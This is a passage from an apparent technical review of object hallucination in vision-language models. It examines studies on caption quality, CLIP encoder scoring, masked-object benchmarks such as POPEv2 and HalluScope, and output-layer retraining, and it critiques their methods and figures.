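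The comparison with captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B better shows the effect of removing errors, because both sets are model-written descriptions. The improved captions had an advantage of 8.8 points before fine-tuning and 5.7 after. Much of their larger advantage over alt-text therefore probably comes simply from having detailed descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the VLMs' descriptions were or how many details they contained, and their own comparison of datasets shows why that matters for this measure. Captions from an older dataset, Capfusion, averaged 24 words, and 72.3% had no hallucinations. The new model's captions for the same images averaged 80 words, and 73.9% had none. These scores are almost equal, but 14% of the details in the older captions were wrong, compared with 5.4% in the new ones.

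The measure also counts wrong attributes and other details, so it doesn't measure object hallucination directly. The experiment is still unusually relevant because it varies both the captions and the number of image-text pairs in pre-training, then checks free-form descriptions.

### Training for concise answers

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, published in June 2026, tries to measure how much of a drop in hallucination comes from training a model to be more concise. DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that it works.

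The study uses models from DatologyAI's earlier paper, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). The baseline models trained on about ten million single-image examples from the open dataset MAmmoTH-VL. For the other models, the company removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mix of tasks, and added synthetic data. Both groups trained on 25 billion tokens with the same encoder, language models and procedure, in versions of about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters.

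MAmmoTH-VL is a collection of instruction data, including questions about images, documents and charts. The results are therefore more relevant to instruction tuning than to pre-training on web captions, although DatologyAI describes this as pre-training and did no fine-tuning afterward. The curation also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these results which change mattered.

For hallucination, the study compares the two-billion-parameter models on DetailCaps, a test of detailed captions. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into separate claims and compared them with three reference captions:

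| | Baseline | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 2,449 | 993 |
| Hallucinated claims per caption | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Hallucinated claims per 1,000 characters | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Precision | 81.5% | 83.3% |

The curated model made 19% fewer hallucinated claims per caption, but its captions were 59% shorter. The study splits the change into two parts:

change in hallucinations = (change in length × old rate) + (new length × change in rate)

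When the error rate is measured per character, the total change of −0.47 consists of −1.46 from caption length and +0.99 from the error rate. By this calculation, the shorter captions account for more than the entire improvement. The study's figures imply that the curated model made about twice as many errors per character, although the study describes the two models' accuracy per character as similar.

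Precision, the share of checkable claims that the references supported, was slightly higher for the curated model, and the difference was about 4.5 times the usual variation between training runs. The published figures imply roughly 13.2 checkable claims per caption from the baseline model and 11.9 from the curated model, so the curated model's captions made only about 10% fewer claims despite being much shorter.

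Characters are a poor unit here, since a wordy caption can be long without naming more things. Using claims instead in the same formula gives about −0.26 from making fewer claims and −0.21 from making fewer errors per claim. These are estimates, because they combine averages over many captions, but they suggest that the curated model made fewer claims and was slightly more accurate.

The judge also wasn't given the images, so it could count a real object as a hallucination if all three references left it out, or accept an error that also appeared in a reference. The scoring method greatly affected the results. Qwen3.5-4B came last of 14 models when DatologyAI ranked them by how many of their words appeared in the references, but first when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the claims.

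## Why do hallucinations survive large-scale training?

Researchers disagree about what causes the hallucinations that remain in VLMs after large-scale training. The candidates are the vision encoder, the language model, the final layer that scores each possible word, and the user's question. Some evidence supports each candidate, but more image-text pairs would only help with some of them. For example, an encoder can learn to recognize more objects from extra pairs, but ordinary captions don't teach a model to reject a question with a false assumption.

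### Can CLIP tell a correct caption from an altered one?

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, tested CLIP on its own, without a language model that writes text. Their benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30K (another set of captioned photographs) and the out-of-domain part of NoCaps. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 captions that GPT-4 altered:

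- In 21 of them, GPT-4 added one to three absent objects, chosen in the same three ways as POPE's.
- In the other six, it removed one or two real objects, or changed another detail if the caption didn't mention those objects.

An encoder passes if it gives the correct caption the highest score. Random guessing would pass 3.6% of the time. CLIP ViT-L/14, which many VLMs use, passed 19.0% of the time, and the largest version of SigLIP passed 39.6% of the time.

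More training data didn't reliably help. BLIP succeeded 47.1% of the time after training on 14 million images but only 36.7% after training on 129 million, with the same number of parameters. X-VLM's success rate fell from 38.7% to 27.7% when its training data grew from 4 million to 16 million images. The larger datasets may have had noisier captions, which could have caused the drops instead of the extra quantity.

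Liu and colleagues partly blame CLIP's contrastive training for hallucinations. The wrong captions in this training belong to other images, so most are easy to reject. If a photograph shows a dog on a couch and the other captions describe a ski slope and a plate of pasta, the encoder can pick the right caption by recognizing the dog, without learning whether there is also a lamp. More pairs of the same kind would mostly add easy comparisons.

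They therefore retrained CLIP on 16,000 images, with the altered captions as extra wrong answers. The main part of the loss was:

loss = − log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s is the score for how well a caption matches the image, s⁺ is the score of the correct caption, and τ is a scaling constant. The sum runs over the correct caption, the captions of other images and the altered captions. The loss is high when an altered caption scores close to the correct one, so CLIP has to learn the difference between them.

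A version of ViT-L/14 with sharper images improved from 23.3% to 88.8% on OHD-Caps. Just 160 training images were enough to raise its score from about 20% to 60%. But when Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder, its descriptions hardly changed:

| | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_s on COCO | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| CHAIR_i on COCO | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| Coverage on COCO | 79.1% | 79.2% |
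| TNR on yes/no questions about NoCaps images | 61% | 79% |
| Present objects recognized in NoCaps images | 92.7% | 84.0% |

The TNR figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. LLaVA became much better at rejecting absent objects when asked about them directly, partly because it answered "no" more often in general. Its descriptions changed little, which suggests that CLIP's failure on OHD-Caps isn't the main reason LLaVA invents objects when it writes freely.

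### Scoring each noun separately

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, argue that CLIP already has much of the necessary information and that the usual way of scoring captions hides it. Instead of scoring only the whole caption, they also score each noun and take the average:

noun-level score = (score of the caption + sum of the scores of its N nouns) / (N + 1)

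Suppose an image shows a dog on a couch. CLIP gives "a dog on a couch" a score of 0.30 and "a dog and a cat on a couch" a score of 0.31, so the wrong caption ranks higher. Scored individually, "dog" gets 0.26, "couch" 0.24 and "cat" 0.16. The noun-level score averages a caption's score with the scores of its nouns. This gives (0.30 + 0.26 + 0.24)/3, or about 0.27, for the correct caption and (0.31 + 0.26 + 0.16 + 0.24)/4, or about 0.24, for the wrong one, so the correct caption now ranks higher.

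Without any training, this method raised CLIP's accuracy on OHD-Caps from 22.6% to 62.2% for COCO images and from 12.4% to 46.6% for NoCaps images. Some of the gain may come from giving higher scores to captions with fewer nouns. If single nouns usually score lower than whole captions, adding any noun lowers the average, even if the object is in the image. Comparing captions with and without an extra object that is in the image would test this.

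#### Do the two results conflict?

The results themselves are compatible. Both scoring methods used the same encoder and the same output for each image, so the improvement must come from how the noun-level method uses that output. CLIP's output contained more information about the objects than its whole-caption score reflected. But noun-level scoring still selected a wrong caption for 38% of the COCO images and 53% of the NoCaps images, and retrained versions of CLIP did much better. Oh and Hwang accept that further training may improve the encoder.

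They also offer a possible reason why retraining CLIP did so little for LLaVA's descriptions. Much of the improvement may have been in CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use. Retraining changed the text encoder's output differently for captions with and without invented objects. It also changed the image encoder's output, but by similar amounts whether or not the original CLIP had chosen the right caption.

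Another of Oh and Hwang's arguments seems to rest on a misprint. They say the retrained encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy on COCO questions from 85.4% to 81.2%, but the precision and recall in the same table imply an accuracy of about 88%, which would be an improvement.

Neither study directly tests what LLaVA can see. CLIP's score uses a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each patch.

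#### Filtering the pre-training pairs

Oh and Hwang also used their score to remove poorly matched pairs from LLaVA's pre-training data. They trained only the connecting layer, between a CLIP encoder and the language model Llama 2 7B, and then measured accuracy on POPE:

| Share of pairs removed | Noun-level score | Ordinary CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
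| 30% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| 60% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points in the best of five attempts, but the other four changed it by about one point or less. These models barely beat the 50% that a model can get on POPE by always answering "yes," probably because they had no instruction tuning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that removing mismatched pairs reduces hallucination, and it can't show whether a benefit would survive later training.

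### Poor vision or strong expectations?

*NoLan* attributes hallucinations mostly to the language model. One of its experiments took questions from POPE's random set that LLaVA-1.5 had answered incorrectly and tested the model's CLIP encoder on them alone, comparing each image with the text "A photo of a [object]." The encoder was right 83% of the time, which suggests that it had recognized the objects but the language model had not used that information.

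However, the published precision and recall imply that about 82% of these questions were about objects that were present, which LLaVA had missed rather than invented. CLIP answered "yes" about 96% of the time and rejected only about 15% of the absent objects. Always answering "yes" would have scored almost as well, so the experiment is not good evidence that CLIP can catch objects LLaVA invents.

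A second experiment compared LLaVA's word probabilities with those its language model produced from the text alone. The two diverged less when LLaVA's answer was wrong (0.46) than when it was correct (1.20). This fits the idea that the language model's expectations caused the errors, but an unclear image could also produce a low divergence, because in the Bayesian account, weak visual evidence barely changes the initial expectation.

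Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that poor vision causes hallucinations, especially when answers are short. Adding noise, reducing the resolution or using a weaker encoder lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger SigLIP encoder raised accuracy from 84.2% to 86.4%, which removed only about one error in seven. Vision clearly matters, as the earlier image-resolution experiment also showed, but damaging a model's vision doesn't show how many of its original errors came from poor vision.

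Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on pairs of nearly identical images. They created each pair by making tiny changes to an image's pixels until the model's answer flipped from right to wrong, then trained the model to match the text with the original image instead of the altered one. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA's TNR rose from about 65% to 78%, and it still recognized about 91% of the objects present. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy also improved after this training. It recognized more of the objects present (85% instead of 78%), but it also affirmed more absent objects, which lowered its TNR from about 95% to 90%.

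### Hiding objects in training images

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, places the fault at the very end of the language model. Its first author, Yifan Li, also led the work on POPE. The research team built the POPEv2 benchmark like this:

1. They took 500 random images from COCO's training set.
2. In each image, they chose an object that filled between 5% and 25% of the picture and covered it with a black rectangle. People checked that the object was no longer visible.
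3. They asked about the object in both versions of the image, as in "Is there a laptop in the image?"

The correct answer is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the masked one, so the TNR covers only the masked images:

| Model | TNR on masked images | Objects recognized in original images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% | 94.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% | 92.8% |
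| InternVL2-26B | 65.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% | 94.6% |

Larger language models didn't do better, and in the Qwen2-VL family they did much worse. The smallest Qwen2-VL also missed more of the visible objects, so it was somewhat more biased toward answering "no." But this bias explains only part of its advantage, because its overall accuracy was still higher, at 91.3% compared with 79.4% for the largest.

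The team attributes these errors to shallow associations learned from the training images. The comparison with unseen images mentioned earlier covered only LLaVA-1.5, which had a higher F1 on a version of the test made from COCO's validation images, according to the paper's appendix. The team also had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for images from its training data. These captions contained many invented objects, although the original ones had almost none, so the model hadn't simply copied false captions.

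### Is a black patch a fair test of absence?

A black rectangle covers an object without removing it from the scene. In one POPEv2 example, a woman and a girl are looking at a laptop. With the laptop covered, a person might reasonably guess that it is still behind the rectangle. "No" is the right answer if the question is about what is visible, but that isn't clear from the wording.

This could also explain why the larger Qwen2-VL models did worse. A stronger language model may be better at inferring what the rectangle covers. If so, some of its "yes" answers are good guesses about the original scene, even though they count as hallucinations.

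The patch can also affect what a model describes. In one example, *See or Guess* (2024) compares captions for two edited versions of a photograph, one with an area masked and the other with that area filled in by an image generator. BLIP-2 mentioned a black bag in the masked version, and a metal gear and a credit card in the filled-in one. The model may have mistaken the mask for a bag, but the original photograph contained black shopping bags, so this example can't confirm that.

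Filling the gap with a plausible background would be a better test of absence. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each of a set of COCO images this way to test whether a model still detects it from context. The filling can leave the object's outline visible, so *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) enlarges the area to be filled. Effects beyond the outline, such as a shadow, can still reveal the object, as *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes for images of traffic.

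POPEv2 measures how much a model relies on context when a black patch hides an object, so LLaVA's true negative rate of 49% doesn't mean that it would wrongly identify half of all absent objects as present in ordinary photographs. The masking affects the comparison between seen and unseen images less, because both sets had black patches.

### Is the output layer to blame?

The output layer of a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score:

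score(word) = w · h

h is the model's internal vector at the last position in the text, and w is the vector that the output layer stores for that word. A higher score gives the word a higher probability. The POPEv2 team concludes that LLaVA's internal vectors contain the right information about objects but that the output layer fails to use it.

#### Evidence from internal probes

Their main evidence comes from linear probes, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal vectors. The team trained probes to detect dogs from the vectors inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, using ordinary COCO photographs, half of which contained a dog. They then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which a black patch covered the dog.

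The accuracy of probes on the image vectors fell from 100% to 94.9% at deeper layers of the language model. The least accurate probe was correct for 168 photographs, while LLaVA's own answers were correct for only 143, or 80.8%.

That difference of 25 photographs is too small to establish that the output layer is the main cause of hallucination. The test covered one type of object and one model, and dogs seem unusually easy, since LLaVA rejected 81% of the masked dogs but only 49% of the masked objects in POPEv2 as a whole. In addition, the correct answer was "no" for all 177 photographs, so if the black patch made a probe more likely to answer "no" for any reason, its accuracy would go up.

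The probes also averaged the vectors from many positions, while the output layer receives only the vector at the last position. Some information could therefore be lost before it reaches the output layer.

#### Scores for objects that often appear together

The team also examined LLaVA's output scores as it captioned an image with a remote, a bed and a person. Among objects not in the image, a TV and a laptop had higher scores than objects that rarely appear with a remote. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern. The experiments with up to 100 billion training examples suggest that more data from the same source wouldn't remove such associations.

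But we can't tell from this pattern where the association comes from, because a word's score depends on both w and h. The vector h that reaches the output layer may already be biased toward a TV.

#### Retraining only the output layer

If the output layer is responsible, changing it alone should reduce hallucination. The team tested this with a method called Obliviate:

1. The VLM writes new captions for images from its training data.
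2. A program finds the invented objects by comparing the captions with the known objects in each image.
3. It extracts the phrase around each invented object, such as "there is a chair."
4. Training makes these phrases less likely and the correct training text more likely. Only the output layer changes.

The loss combines the two goals:

loss = − Σ log p(correct text) + α Σ log p(phrases with invented objects)

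The constant α controls how strongly the training discourages the invented phrases. The team used 12,000 captions with hallucinations and 36,000 other examples for LLaVA-1.5, and 2,000 and 8,000 for the other models.

They measured the effect on POPEv2 and on Object HalBench, which has models describe images. This table shows the results before and after retraining, with the share of objects recognized afterward calculated from the published scores:

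| Model | TNR on POPEv2 | Objects recognized on POPEv2 | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

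Most of the models rejected far more masked objects but also missed more visible ones, so part of the change was a greater tendency to answer "no." Overall accuracy still improved in all five. Descriptions improved substantially only in LLaVA-1.5, where 1,000 captions with hallucinations were enough to produce half the gain. In the two larger Qwen2-VL models, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by less than half a percentage point, so very little of their remaining hallucination comes from a fault that this training can correct.

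Retraining only the output layer was a good practical choice. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9 to 83.4, whereas retraining the whole model with the same method lowered it to 80.4. But retraining the output layer can also compensate for an error that began earlier in the model.

Evidence suggests that many errors begin before the output layer. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They added noise to a model's visual input, then restored the normal output of one internal component at a time to measure how much each one affected the answer. The components linked to false "yes" answers were mostly in the early layers and near the two ends of the network. Weakening them reduced hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The experiment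 didn't examine the output layer itself, but the results make it unlikely that this layer is the only source of the problem.

### Did more training data have only a limited effect?

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* starts from the premise that scaling up data has done little to reduce hallucination. Its example is Qwen2-VL, which still invents objects after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. This shows that hallucination persists after large-scale training, but not that adding data had little effect.

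The paper's results could suggest that scaling up pre-training data greatly reduces object hallucination. On Object HalBench, 46.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 15.7% of Qwen2-VL-7B's. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned, 25.1% were not in the image, compared with 9.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

But the two models differ in much more than data. Qwen2-VL has a different encoder and language model, and it can process images at different resolutions instead of shrinking them all to one size. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which also handles larger images but had far less training data than Qwen2-VL, reached 17.7%, so most of the gap can close without trillion-token training. The paper doesn't give coverage or caption length for these descriptions either, so some of the difference could come from what the models mentioned.

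### Which design choices go with which errors?

*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models on CoSimUE, a benchmark that separates errors caused by objects that often appear together from errors caused by objects that look alike.

An image generator made altered versions of 500 COCO photographs. For co-occurrence errors, GPT-5 suggested objects that would fit the scene, and the generator used these suggestions to change the image. For similarity errors, the description stayed the same and the generator made small random visual changes. People rejected about three-quarters of the generated images.

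Each question has a different correct answer for the original and the altered image, and a model has to get both right, so it can't score well by always answering "yes." GPT-5 succeeded on 71.0% of the co-occurrence pairs and 75.9% of the similarity pairs. Qwen3-VL scored 76.9% and 79.3%, and GLM-4.5 did best with 83.4% and 89.1%. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 28.9% and 35.6%.

He and colleagues also compared versions of the same model:

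| Change | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language model in LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Larger language model in BLIP-2 | 30.9% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 31.0% |
| Sharper images in LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights of LLaVA-1.5-13B instead of a small added set | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
| From LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.9% → 61.0% | 47.7% → 71.8% |

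Sharper images helped more with similar objects, while more extensive fine-tuning helped more with objects that often appear together. This makes sense because a wallet is easier to tell from a computer mouse in a sharper image, and fine-tuning can change which objects the model predicts on a desk.

However, the evidence for these patterns is thin. The published percentages imply only 174 similarity pairs, so the three-point gain from sharper images amounts to about five pairs. The largest improvement, from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6, came from sharper images and better instruction data together.

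The effect of language model size is even less clear. He et al. conclude that larger language models slightly reduce co-occurrence errors. But their other tables show that LLaVA-1.5 did about 6 points worse on co-occurrence and 12 points worse on similarity with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. They attribute the reduction in co-occurrence errors to better language models in their abstract, but to better alignment between images and text in their conclusion. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the number of pre-training pairs.

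CoSimUE also has 100 questions whose answers aren't in the image, such as "In which city was this photo taken?" Six language models rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, with a maximum total score of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0, LLaVA-1.6-13B 60.0, GLM-4.5 48.7 and GPT-5 38.6. GLM-4.5 was the best at the paired questions but only average among the newer models on these, so a model that recognizes objects well doesn't necessarily express uncertainty when it should.

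### When the question itself is misleading

*When Prompts Override Vision* introduced HalluScope, a benchmark that compares the influence of the image, the model's expectations and the wording of the question. It uses two sets of 3,000 COCO images and asks four questions about each image. For a photograph of a baseball game, the questions were about:

- a present object: "Does the image contain a baseball bat?"
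- a random absent object: "Is a statue present in the image?"
- a plausible absent object: "Does the image contain a baseball cap?"
- a false assumption: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

To choose the plausible object, a program added up each absent object's PMI with everything in the scene and took the highest total. This table shows how often three models answered correctly. For the last question, a correct answer has to reject the false assumption:

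| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The research team concludes that hallucinations come mainly from expectations and misleading wording, because the models are good at recognizing present objects and rejecting random ones. The questions containing false assumptions are strong evidence for the effect of wording. LLaVA rejected absent objects, such as the baseball cap, in 58.5% of cases when the third question asked about them directly, but in only 5.9% when the question assumed they were present, although the images and objects were the same.

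The evidence against poor vision as the cause is weaker. A model needs very little visual detail to tell that there is no statue at a baseball game, but it may have to distinguish a cap from a helmet to tell that there is no baseball cap. The lower scores for plausible objects could therefore come from a strong expectation that the object is present, an unclear view, or both.

The labels may also favor Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models tested. When an object detector gave an uncertain result, the team used Qwen2-VL-7B to determine whether the object was present. Some of the objects it rejected became "absent" objects in the benchmark, which could raise its score compared with the other models.

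Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6% of the false assumptions, so newer models have become much better at this. Later training can produce a similar improvement without more pre-training. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on 20,000 preference pairs each, including many that reward a model for pointing out that an object is absent. LLaVA went from rejecting 5.9% of the false assumptions to 84.7%, and Qwen2-VL from 58.0% to 82.8%. Both models also became worse at recognizing objects that were present, with LLaVA falling from 94.9% to 84.3% and Qwen2-VL only from 93.3% to 92.0%.
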